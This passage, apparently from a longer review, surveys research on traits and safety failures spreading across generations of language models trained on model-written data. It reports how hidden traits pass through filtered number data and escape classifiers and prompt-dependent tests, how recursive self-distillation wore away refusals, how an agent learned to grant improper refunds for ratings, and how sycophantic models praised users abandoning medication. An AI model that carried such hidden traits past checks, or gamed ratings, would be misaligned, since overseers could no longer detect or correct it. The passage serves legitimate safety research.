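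Egan and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that the student moves towards the teacher, which is slightly too strong because the overlap can be zero. The theorem also covers only one small step, whereas real students take many. It concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't directly cover a teacher whose trait comes only from a system prompt. The theorem is a reason not to expect a negative gain in the recursion for error, but it doesn't show whether the gain is close to 0 or close to 1.

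### How widely the effect appears

Van der Weijden and colleagues reran the animal experiment and confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In Llama 3.1, one other team found the effect and another did not.

The strength of the effect also depends on the trait. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Training on chess moves instead of numbers weakened the effect, and using one-digit instead of three-digit numbers strengthened it, which the team had not expected. Egan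 and colleagues have since found subliminal learning on seven further tasks, all with Qwen.

A developer can't assume that a given trait will pass through a given dataset, and can't rule it out by inspecting the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher model's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance.

### What carries the trait

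*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. Adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can shift a model's behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. The team measured the average change in the teacher's activations when a system prompt gave it a trait, and the average change in the student's activations from training. The two changes pointed in similar directions and grew more alike as training went on.

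They also removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, leaving the system prompt in place, and the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they reversed the change that training had made along the student's vector, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared.

In this account, a vector for loving cats has obvious effects, such as more mentions of cats, and incidental effects on everything else the model writes, including numbers. The filter removes the obvious effects. A student with the same internal structure can reproduce the incidental ones by learning the vector, which also makes it love cats. A model with a different internal structure represents cats differently, so the incidental effects don't correspond to the same vector. When researchers steered an OLMo model with its own trait vectors, the model became worse at predicting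 the numbers of a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

The account also predicts which traits will pass on. Across 16 animals, the better the vector alone could change Qwen's preference, the better students tended to learn that preference (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector didn't change the preference and students didn't learn it. But the vector doesn't explain the whole effect in Qwen, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that it does.

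Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, draw attention to how the students train. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's large tables of weights, the fine-tuned model uses

W + (α/r)·B·A,

where B and A are much thinner tables and α sets the size of the addition. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the change can have. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passed on best at a middle rank, which varied by animal, and that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

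The table shows how often Qwen students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned them 8.9 percent of the time. Training always used Qwen's default system prompt, and the two columns differ only in the system prompt used during the test.

| LoRA rank | Tested with the default prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
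| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 12.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

Removing a one-line prompt removed most of the subliminal learning effect. Nief and colleagues traced the effect to single words. When they switched the LoRA addition on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in that prompt, most of the effect for cats and eagles returned. When they switched the addition off for that word and on everywhere else, the effect nearly vanished. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and is an unreliable way for traits to spread.

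Like the other team, Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights. But they found that steering vectors can still pass to the student under such training, though more weakly and less consistently, so they treat low rank as a condition that strengthens a real mechanism. The optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, also mattered. The student picked up the trait with Adam, which scales the change to each weight separately, but not with the simplest optimizer.

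Hu and colleagues' results make these failures less reassuring. The team searched for the system prompt that would best predict a teacher's number sequences, and 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the right animal. The search worked even on some datasets from which students had learned no trait, so the information was in the data but training hadn't passed it on to the students. When the team changed the training method, for instance by adjusting only the table that converts words into numbers, students of models that had seemed immune acquired the trait. A lineage might therefore carry a trait in its data through a generation that doesn't show it, and a later change of training method might bring it out. Nobody has tested this over several generations.

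It is also unclear which results apply to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

### Ten generations of number sequences

All of these experiments stop after one step. Vo and colleagues ran ten steps in each of three separate lineages. They began each lineage by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 short exchanges in which every answer mentioned owls. This model, the teacher, generated 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept only those made of digits, spaces and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on the remaining continuations, had it generate 30,000 of its own, and repeated the process with another fresh copy each time. Only the teacher was fine-tuned on text containing the word "owl".

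To measure the preference, the team asked each model 20 questions that called for choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 56 percent, and the tenth generation in 21 percent (18 to 25 percent, depending on the lineage). Unmodified Qwen never mentioned them in 300 answers. A person who checked 340 of the answers without knowing which models had written them agreed with the count every time.

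The rate fell most in the first step, but that step differed from the others because the training data changed from owl text to numbers. Over the next nine steps, the rate fell by about 10 percent per generation, so the gain (the ratio of each generation's rate to the previous one's) was about 0.9.

The team also compared the activations of the owl-loving teachers with those of unmodified Qwen, took the average difference as a direction, and measured how far each student had moved along it. For each lineage, they used only the other two lineages' teachers to find the direction. First-generation students had moved 71 to 80 percent as far as their teachers, and tenth-generation students about 57 percent. By generation ten, the internal change had shrunk by less than half, while the behaviour had shrunk by almost four-fifths.

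### When the behaviour disappears and the probe still responds

The two measures diverged further when the team changed the system prompt from Qwen's default, which all the training had used. The table shows the results for other prompts, combined across the three lineages. The last column compares each probe reading with the reading under the default prompt.

| System prompt during the test | Teachers mentioning owls | Generation ten mentioning owls | Generation ten on the probe |
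|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| A prompt naming the model as ChatGPT | 97% | 2% | 67% |
| Empty | 80% | 0% | 30% |

With an empty prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the probe gave a positive reading on every question. A developer who tested only behaviour, and only with that prompt, would have concluded that the trait was gone.

But a positive reading doesn't prove that the preference is still there. In another lineage, the trait never passed on, yet the probe still gave readings of 15 to 18 percent of the teacher's level under the default prompt. Vo and colleagues therefore tested for the preference more directly. They took the average difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and those of untouched Qwen, and added it to the untouched model's activations while it answered. With the strongest addition they report, Qwen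 mentioned owls in 21 percent of its answers under the default prompt and 19 percent under the empty one. The same procedure with the failed lineage, or with a control lineage that never had the trait, produced no mentions of owls.

The student's internal change could thus produce the behaviour under a prompt where the student itself never showed it. Most likely, training had tied the behaviour to the default prompt, much as Nief and colleagues found after a single step. Testing in the wrong context can therefore lead to an estimate of zero for a lineage's gain, even when a different prompt would reveal the trait.

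### Slow decay or a floor

Over more generations, the preference might fade to nothing or settle at a lower level. Vo and colleagues fitted a curve of each kind to the rate of owl answers at generation n:

Decay to zero: 0.57 × 0.91ⁿ

Decay to a floor: 0.23 + 0.44 × 0.73ⁿ

At generation ten, the first curve gives 22 percent and the second 25 percent, a difference that chance alone could easily produce with 180 answers per generation. By generation thirty, the curves would give 3 percent and 23 percent, so testing a lineage three times as long could probably distinguish them. The curve with a floor fits the existing points slightly better, but Vo and colleagues treat the floor only as a hypothesis.

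In the simple recursion, a trait always fades to zero if the gain is constant and below 1 and there is no push. The control lineage barely moved on the probe in two generations, so there is no sign of a push towards owls. Without one, the trait could level off above zero only if the gain rose towards 1 as the trait weakened. The measured gain did rise. For the behaviour, it averaged 0.86 between generations one and five and 0.93 between five and ten, and on the probe it went from 0.955 to 0.985. If the probe's present trend continued, its reading would still be about 51 percent of the teacher's at generation thirty and 45 percent at generation one hundred. But a gain can keep rising without getting close enough to 1 to stop the decline.

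These figures also come from favourable cases. The team chose one of the three lineages in advance and the other two because their teachers produced a lot of usable numbers. Eight teachers differed only in their random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number replies that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. The teacher with the lowest share kept answering the number task in words and left its student only 444 examples, and its lineage was the one in which the trait failed to pass on.

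The small amount of data is probably enough to explain the failure. When Vo and colleagues cut a successful teacher's number data to 444 examples, its students mentioned owls in 4 percent of their answers to an earlier set of questions, down from 37 percent. Two other teachers, trained with larger LoRA additions, mentioned owls in 72 and 83 percent of their replies to the number task. A fault that appears this often is easier to filter out than one that rarely appears in the text. The filter removed most of those replies, and these two teachers' students hardly mentioned owls.

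The study covers one harmless preference, one model and one training method. It shows that a hidden trait can last through ten generations of restarts, but it provides little evidence about how often that would happen.

### Traits that show in the training text

Model-written training data usually isn't limited to digits, and one might expect a trait that appears openly in the text to grow with each generation. Roe and colleagues tested seven such traits: sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, a superstitious belief in luck, a mystical tone they called bliss, and pessimism about Nvidia's stock.

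They used a small set of examples to give a seed model each trait. One example for misalignment advised a user to put an entire bonus into a single start-up. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the seed model's answers to open-ended requests for advice, and repeated the process with each new model's answers. Another model scored each generation's answers to 12 questions for trait strength and coherence, both on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score rose at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth generation or later.

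Most traits held steady or faded, depending on small changes in the setup. The belief in luck grew when it was instilled with 24 examples and each generation passed on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant when each generation passed on 250 or 1,000 answers, and in longer runs it lasted at least 20 generations.

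A constant trait, as in that last result, means a gain of about 1, so an inherited fault would not fade. The result is therefore less reassuring than Roe and colleagues suggest. They take it as good news because a new model shows a trait at most as strongly as the one before. Developers train on far more than 1,000 examples. Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning used about 2.3 million, so if the pattern holds at that scale, lasting traits are a more realistic worry than the erratic growth seen with 30 or 40 examples.

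The team also had models write standalone documents, which are closer to the web text used in pretraining. They tested three traits (bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia) in four models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs, or about 4 percent. In two of the clearest cases, it grew with 30 documents per generation but held steady or faded with 50, so the growth looks more like chance in a small sample than a general tendency to compound.

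Roe and colleagues repeated some of the chat experiments with new random seeds to see whether growth would recur. When they kept the original seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in only 1 of 170. For hopelessness, 14 planted examples produced almost no trait while 16 produced a strong one, so a retrained seed model often lacked the trait from the start, which explains part of the drop. The experiment shows that growth is hard to reproduce, but it doesn't show how often a trait grows once it is firmly established. Growth was somewhat more reliable in the document version, where it still occurred after several changes to the training settings.

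Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew. The model with the strongest belief in luck ended up producing little except rows of lucky emojis, and the hopeless models repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues call this loss of coherence a natural shield against extreme growth and consider such traits self-defeating. Their sycophantic models were a partial exception. They repeated phrases of praise but stayed fluent, and they applauded users who planned to stop taking their medication or replace surgery with essential oils. A developer who checked only for incoherent text could miss this. The team did find reliable growth in one other setting, preference training in which each generation started from the previous one's weights.

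By contrast, Ze Wang and colleagues had found in 2025 that political bias grew when GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, trained repeatedly on political documents it had written. Roe and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect snowballing. Their own experiments tested more traits, mostly in newer and larger models, with up to 70 billion weights, and used mainly personal advice or general documents rather than political writing.

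The origin of the trait may matter more than any of these. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the original model showed weakly or not at all, and each restart began from that model. If GPT-2 already had some of the political bias, repeated learning would be expected to strengthen it, as in the Bayesian account where learners converge to their prior. On this account, traits foreign to the model tend to fade and traits it already has tend to grow, but neither study varied the two separately.

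## Do errors grow when the same weights are trained again and again?

In the restart experiments, a trait could last only if the training data carried it. Developers often keep the weights too. They release a model, collect ratings of its answers, and train the same model further, so each change stays until later training reverses it. When Roe and colleagues kept the weights between rounds and used preference training, three of the four traits they planted clearly grew from round to round.

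### Preference training in a loop

Their method was direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each pair, it calculates a margin, m, and a loss that training tries to reduce:

m = ln[P(preferred)/R(preferred)] − ln[P(rejected)/R(rejected)]

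loss = −ln σ(β·m)

P is the probability of a response under the model, R is its probability under the reference model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves the probability of the rejected one, m rises to 1.39. The loss then falls to 0.45 if β is 0.4, but only to 0.63 if β is 0.1. So with a small β, the model has to move much further from the reference before the loss becomes small.

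Roe and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights a trait by training it on 100 such pairs. In each later round, they trained the latest model further, using its own responses as the preferred ones and the original model's responses as the rejected ones. They assumed that users always prefer the newer model, so nobody rated the responses. The setup is a simplified version of a company that keeps updating its product based on user ratings.

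At first the trained models scored about the same as the original. The belief in luck and the mystical "bliss" tone then grew strongly, and in some runs became extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately. Misalignment barely grew, although the team thinks it might with more examples or more aggressive settings. The traits grew across a wide range of settings, whereas in the imitation experiments a small change often made the growth disappear.

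The text also stayed more coherent than in those experiments, and the coherence score remained high in most runs where the belief in luck grew. The number of plausible next words also rose at first, so the model was not repeating one stock response. However, three runs with large training sets and low values of β became incoherent. Even in the better runs, sentences became much shorter, which a developer could notice. Roe and colleagues consider this their most worrying setting because a model can become clearly more biased and still seem to work.

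When the team restarted every round from the original model, the growth almost vanished. It appeared only when they combined a large set of pairs with a learning rate that stayed constant instead of falling during training, and even then the score stopped rising after the second round.

### Why the pressure adds up

How much a trait grows over repeated training depends heavily on where each round starts. Suppose each round of preference training raises a trait score by 5 points from wherever the model starts. If the weights carry over, the score rises by 50 points in ten rounds. If every round starts from the original model, the score is only 5 points higher after ten rounds, because each restart discards the previous increase. The 5-point increase is a constant push in the recursion for error, and it accumulates only if something preserves the earlier pushes.

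The push in the experiment may not have been constant, since a model with a stronger trait also writes preferred responses that show it more strongly. Suppose each round adds 5 points plus a fifth of the previous model's score:

Restart: e(n+1) = 5 + 0.2·e(n)

Continued training: e(n+1) = e(n) + 5 + 0.2·e(n)

| Round | Restart | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
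| 3 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 37.2 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 82.5 |

The training pairs have the same effect in both columns. Keeping the weights adds 1 to the gain, raising it from 0.2 to 1.2. With restart, the score almost stops rising after the second round, much as it did in the one restart setting where Roe and colleagues saw growth.

The choice of reference model may also contribute. The reference was the model that began each round, so it was always the original model with restart but the latest model with continued training. In continued training, the penalty for moving away from the reference therefore applied only to change within a round, not to total drift from the original model. A safety test that compares each model only with its predecessor has the same weakness. Since restart changed both the starting weights and the reference, the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered. Continued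 training with the original model as a fixed reference would help separate the two effects.

The belief in luck still grew reliably when the team took the rejected responses from the model before the latest one instead of from the original model. This is closer to a company comparing two recent versions of its product. Those versions may differ only slightly, but a preference pair records only which response won, not by how much. Each round starts with a loss of 0.69 on every pair, however similar the responses are, so even a slight difference can give training a direction.

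Carrying the weights over did not by itself make traits grow. The team trained one model repeatedly on documents it had written, without restarts or preference pairs, and found no significant growth. They also repeated runs in which hopelessness in chat responses had grown, using the same seed model. It grew again in 20 of 30 runs with restarts and 16 of 30 with continued training. The table summarises the four combinations.

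| Training in each round | Restart | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the latest model | Traits mostly hold steady or fade | No more growth than with restart |
| Prefer the latest model to an earlier one | Little or no growth | Reliable growth for most traits tested |

The growing length of answers in Ren and colleagues' preference training fits this pattern, since their model also kept its weights between rounds.

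Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build directly on one another. If each round adds 5 points, restarting after every fourth round would limit the increase to 20 points. But a restart also discards any useful changes from the earlier rounds, so the developer has to train those in again. They also propose, but have not tested, alternating preference training with ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed, carefully chosen dataset.

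They name sycophancy as a trait likely to grow in practice, because users may consistently prefer answers that agree with them. But they did not include it in the preference experiments, which all used one small model. Real users would probably also stop preferring the newer model once a trait became extreme. The pressure toward that trait would then weaken or reverse, so the experiment is better evidence about the early rounds than about where a real lineage would end up.

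### Self-distillation with a harmless cue

A model can also lose an existing safeguard even when nobody plants a trait or asks for preferences. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied models that learn from their own answers. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees some extra text, such as a hint or a user's feedback. The student learns to respond as if it had seen that text too. Developers use the method to improve reasoning, for example by giving the teacher feedback on an earlier attempt.

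At each position in an answer, both versions assign a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the total difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match:

loss = sum over tokens of KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

After each update, the changed model becomes both the new teacher and student. The teacher again sees the extra text, so there is usually still a difference for the student to learn from.

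The team used 20 harmful questions, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. The extra text was a short cue, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Before training, adding either cue to a prompt lowered or did not change how often the models complied with harmful requests. A third cue, used as a control, told the model not to help.

The team also tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests, to see whether any change spread beyond those 20 questions. With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance rose from 31 to 97 percent in Qwen3 14B and from 26 to 94 percent in Phi-4, a Microsoft model that also has 14 billion weights. With "I like Owls", it reached 89 percent in Phi-4. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same. Results were similar on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how harmful an answer is.

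Those figures come from training in which the model wrote its answers with the cue present. Compliance rose less when the model wrote its answers without the cue and only the teacher's probabilities depended on the cue. It reached between 47 and 57 percent with "Excellent", and 73 percent with "I like Owls" in Qwen3.

Two further tests suggest that compliance rose because the teacher was repeatedly updated. In one, the team froze the teacher at the original model while the student kept learning, and compliance did not rise. In the other, they fine-tuned the original model on the teacher's initial safe answers, and compliance fell slightly. Training on the initial answers, even repeatedly, was therefore not enough to make the model unsafe.

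The models kept their scores on tests of school mathematics and instruction-following. A developer who checked only whether training had damaged the models' abilities would have found nothing wrong.

### A small shift in the first words

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words. An update builds part of this shift into the weights. The next teacher starts from the changed weights and gets the cue again, so its probabilities shift a little further. Once an answer opens without a refusal, the model is more likely to continue with the harmful content.

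Suppose, for illustration, that a model initially produces a compliant opening once in 1,000 attempts, that the cue multiplies the odds of this by 1.5, and that the student learns the whole shift in each round. The chance of a compliant opening would then be about 5 percent after 10 rounds, 50 percent after 17, and 96 percent after 25. With a frozen teacher, it would never exceed 0.15 percent. A test with a few dozen questions would probably not detect the change in the first several rounds, even though the cue multiplies the odds by the same amount in every round.

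The team's measurements partly support this explanation. As training continued, the model's probabilities moved further from those of the original model, mainly in the first few tokens. Earlier research also found that safety training mostly affects the start of an answer. But this doesn't explain why the shift goes towards compliance. If a cue initially makes refusals more common, that effect should accumulate and produce more refusals. The cue's effect may change as the weights change, or it may alter the first words in ways that can't be seen in the initial refusal rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and leave open which cues cause the problem.

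They also compared Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights, using "Excellent" as the cue. Compliance fell in the smallest model, and larger models showed larger increases. This may be because larger models respond more strongly to extra text in the prompt, which gives the student more to learn. However, the smaller models complied more often before training, so they had less room to get worse. On SORRY-Bench, compliance rose by 64 points in the largest model and by 66 points in the 14-billion-weight model from the main experiment, so it is unclear whether the effect keeps growing in much larger models.

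The effect also appeared when simulated users replaced the fixed cue. Another language model played users who gave positive feedback or said how they liked explanations presented, and it was told to accept refusals. Compliance in Qwen3 14B rose from 31 to as much as 64 percent. These users did not push for harmful answers, but some asked for clear and useful explanations, which may have encouraged the model to explain. Others had to praise any answer they received, including harmful ones once the model began to produce them.

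Several limits affect how these results apply to a lineage. Training on harmless questions produced the effect only when the team had selected the questions for that purpose, not when they were chosen at random. Mixing random harmless questions with the harmful ones gave uneven results. When 15 of the 20 questions were harmless, Qwen3's compliance rose to 72 percent if it wrote its answers with the cue in view, and fell to 14 percent if it wrote them without it.

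The reported figures also come from selected points in training. Models trained for long enough produced nonsense or repeated the cue, so the team excluded any saved version in which more than 5 percent of answers were broken in this way. From the rest, they chose the version that scored worst for safety on a separate set of questions. The results therefore show how unsafe a model became while still coherent, and a developer who stopped training at another point might see a much smaller change.

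A generation in this experiment is also very short. Each update used one question and one answer, and the reported versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4 trained with "Excellent" came after about 120 and 80 updates. These updates took place within a single small training run, while the forecasts of compounding error concern successive models that each go through many stages of training. The experiment does show that a safeguard can wear away within one of those stages, but it measured willingness to answer harmful requests, which is weak evidence about a model's goals.

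### Agents that update themselves

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools, can change its later behaviour without changing its weights, for example by saving notes, writing new tools or reorganising the steps it follows. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested these kinds of changes as well as changes to the weights, and found safety problems with all of them. But only two of their experiments tracked safety over many rounds.

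In one study, a model with 7 billion weights invented coding tasks and learned by solving them. The researchers ran this process for 200 steps on two versions of the model, and every ten steps they measured how safely each version responded to harmful requests. Safety declined gradually. The team reports that this can happen even when the self-made training data contains nothing openly harmful. After the same kind of self-training, a short course of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

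This decline looks more like push than gain, since each step of training seems to weaken the safeguards a little. The experiment can't show whether an existing error makes the next one larger. It also doesn't show that the self-made tasks caused the decline, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. Training another copy for 200 steps on tasks written by people would help separate the effect of self-made tasks from that of fine-tuning in general.

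The other long experiment changed only an agent's memory. A simulated customer-service agent served users for 100 rounds, saving its actions and the ratings they received. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. In the recursion for error, the first bad refund was noise, but the memory kept it and the agent used it again. The result comes from one scenario and only ten test requests at a time, so it doesn't show how often such jumps happen.

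Shao and colleagues' other experiments tested safety once or compared it before and after updating. The table sets them beside the two longer experiments.

| What changed | Length of the process | Safety tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through self-made coding tasks | 200 steps | Every 10 steps | Gradual decline |
| Customer-service memory | 100 rounds | Every 10 rounds | Sudden decline at round 60 |
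| Memory of coding strategies | 3 rounds | Before and after | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Order of steps in a coding task | 20 rounds | Before and after | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Tools the agent wrote | 2 tasks | During the second task | 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average |

The before-and-after differences are large, but they can't show whether safety fell steadily, fell all at once, or had already started to recover. In the experiment on the order of steps, the researchers found a likely cause in the final design. The agent now wrote three solutions and tended to keep the most detailed one, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous. A single change like this could explain much of the drop without errors building up over 20 rounds.

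The researchers told the coding agent with memory to treat its saved strategies as references and to decide independently. Its refusal rate rose, but only from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, so the memory still had a large effect.

Gong and colleagues, whose September 2026 survey covers this and similar work, report no experiments of their own. They cite studies in which training on a narrow task changed a model's wider behaviour, or in which a model behaved differently when it seemed to be under supervision, and say that such findings do not by themselves establish drift across updates. To measure what updating does, they propose running two matched systems, one that updates and one with the relevant kind of update frozen, and judging both by the same outside standard:

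effect of updating = average result with updates − average result without them

Researchers could test whether an unsafe habit persists by introducing a harmful influence, letting the system update, and then removing the influence while keeping what the system saved. If the habit continues, the saved material is a likely cause.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, ran a test close to this design. Their agents saved successful procedures as skills, which are written instructions for later tasks. Each run had 21 tasks, with harmful and ordinary tasks in alternating groups of three. The agent updated its library of skills after each of the first six groups, and only the library carried over between tasks. The last three tasks were ordinary and took place in a new session. The researchers had checked that an agent without saved skills did these three tasks safely.

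The experiments covered 21 combinations of agent and skill-saving method, all with the same underlying language model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into the new session, where the agent responded to an ordinary request with a harmful action because it followed a procedure from an earlier task. Saving skills also improved performance on ordinary tasks in 15 combinations, so a developer who measured only usefulness would often have judged the updates successful.

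This is good evidence that an unsafe procedure can outlast the request that produced it, but not that small errors grow on their own, because the researchers planted the harmful tasks. They also planted new ones in three of the six groups before an update, so a rise in harm during a run could come from those new tasks rather than from skills already in the library.

For such an agent, the equivalent of a restart is to empty the library, which would remove the useful procedures along with the unsafe ones. Mao and colleagues tried removing only the unsafe parts, by checking each skill when the agent saved it and again when a later task called for it. In tests with one of the agents, these checks reduced harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent of tasks. They also made the agent less useful in that session, because later tasks needed some of the deleted steps.

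## Does fresh human data stop the drift?

Developers rarely train a model only on its predecessor's output; they also add text written by people, along with new ratings and corrections. In the earlier example with a proportion, examples from people moved the long-run average closer to the target, but not all the way. Most research on whether human data can keep a lineage from drifting concerns model collapse, in which quality and diversity decline over the generations. This research measures how well models reproduce their data, not what they aim for, but its mathematics is precise enough to separate the effect of human data on the gain from its effect on the push.

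### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest case of model collapse involves a bell curve, which has only two numbers to learn, its mean and its spread (the standard deviation). Suppose the true curve has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A program draws 100 samples from it and uses their mean and spread to define a new curve. The next generation does the same with 100 samples from the new curve, without access to the original samples.

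If μ(n) is the mean and σ(n) the spread at generation n, the mean moves by

μ(n+1) − μ(n) = σ(n)·z/√100,

where z is a random number of typical size 1. The first fit is therefore off by about 0.1. Nothing pulls the second fit back, because its samples centre on the first fit's mean, so the errors add up like noise at a gain of 1. After 100 generations, the typical error across many lineages (the square root of the average squared error) is 1, as large as the original spread.

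The spread, by contrast, shrinks by about 0.5 percent per generation in a typical lineage, because of two effects combined. Each generation's estimate is typically about 7 percent too high or too low, and these errors don't cancel, because a fall of 7 percent followed by a rise of 7 percent leaves 0.93 × 1.07, or 0.995, of the original. The estimate is also very slightly too low on average.

| Generation | Typical spread with 100 samples | Typical spread with 10,000 samples |
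|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.95 |

As the curve narrows, the mean also moves less, so each lineage ends up producing almost the same value every time. That value is usually wrong, and in about half of all lineages it is more than 0.8 from the true mean. With 10,000 samples per generation, the process takes about 100 times as long, but the final errors are just as large. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proved that the average spread shrinks geometrically for bell curves in any number of dimensions, and that more samples bring the shrinking factor closer to 1.

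The same loss is easier to see with rare events. If an event occurs in 1 percent of cases, a random set of 100 samples has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model that reproduces those samples exactly then gives the event a probability of zero, and the event won't reappear in later generations trained only on that model's output.

### Collapse in a language model

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made this problem widely known. The paper distinguishes early collapse, when a model loses rare events, from late collapse, when its output varies little and barely resembles the original data. It also proves that if a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, its spread goes to zero with probability 1.

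They also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, split into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block, and they trained the next generation on these continuations. They did five runs of nine generations, each with a different random seed.

The researchers measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points, a large loss, though the models still predicted real text better than before any fine-tuning. When given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

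In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. However, these models went through their training data ten times instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original text.

The team generated text with beam search, which probably made the collapse worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it tends to leave out unusual ones, even if the model has learned them well. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, later generations did even worse, so repetition was not the whole explanation.

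### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most earlier studies threw away the old data at every step. On the internet, old text mostly stays available as new text is added. They used linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, to compare mathematically what happens when new data replaces the old and when it is added to the old.

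Their program fits the weights to T noisy examples with d inputs each. It then uses the fitted weights, plus new noise, to generate new outcomes for the same inputs, and fits again. If each generation trains only on the newest outcomes, the expected squared error after n generations is

c·n, where c = s²·d/(T − d − 1)

and s² is the variance of the noise. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved this. Gerstgrasser and his co-authors showed that if each generation keeps all the earlier data as well, the error is

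c·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

A regression with a single weight, w, is enough to explain the fractions. Let E1, E2 and E3 be the errors that noise introduces in the first three batches of data. The first batch gives an estimate of w + E1. The first model generates the second batch, which by itself would give w + E1 + E2. Fitting both batches together averages them:

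second fit = w + E1 + E2/2.

The third batch centres on this value and adds E3. Averaging all three batches gives

third fit = w + E1 + E2/2 + E3/3.

By generation i, the new batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise is scaled by 1/i. The variance it adds is scaled by the square of that fraction, which gives 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

Accumulation also gives later generations more data, which could by itself reduce the error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore analysed a third arrangement, in which each generation discards the old data but receives a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been. The table gives the squared error in multiples of c.

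| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

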